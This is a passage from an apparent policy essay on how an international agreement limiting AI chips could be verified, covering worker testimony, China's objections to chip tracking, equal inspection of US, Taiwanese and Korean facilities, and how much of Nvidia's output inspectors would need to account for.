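In that case, the evidence would most likely come from workers, because packaging, delivering and installing 75,000 chips would involve hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. The employee interviews described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* could matter as much as the cameras, though Chinese workers would need strong protection before they told foreign inspectors anything.

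### China's position and equal inspection

The Chinese government has objected strongly to foreign tracking of chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and asked Nvidia to explain any "backdoor". Nvidia denied that its chips had one. China was objecting to a foreign government's control over chips that Chinese companies had bought, which differs somewhat from rejecting inspections under a treaty it had signed. China does not appear to have taken a public position on foreign inspectors at SMIC or CXMT, but its complaints about "long-arm jurisdiction" suggest that it would refuse any arrangement in which only China opened its factories.

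The United States would therefore almost certainly have to accept equal inspection, with foreign inspectors at data centres and chip plants in the country. Taiwan and South Korea would also have to agree, because most of Nvidia's dies and memory come from there. Having Chinese officials inspect TSMC would be very difficult politically, so an international body would probably have to employ the inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that governments already monitor some private commercial facilities continuously.

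American companies would raise the same objections as SMIC, and they have more secrets to lose. Nvidia's published accounts don't show where its chips are, and China has no reason to trust them as proof that the United States is keeping to a limit on training. The US government might still argue that the accounts reduce its need to be inspected.

China could even ask for stricter checks on the American side. Five per cent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell in 2026 would be about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's output for the year. If neither side could hide more than 44,000, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.2% of Nvidia's production.
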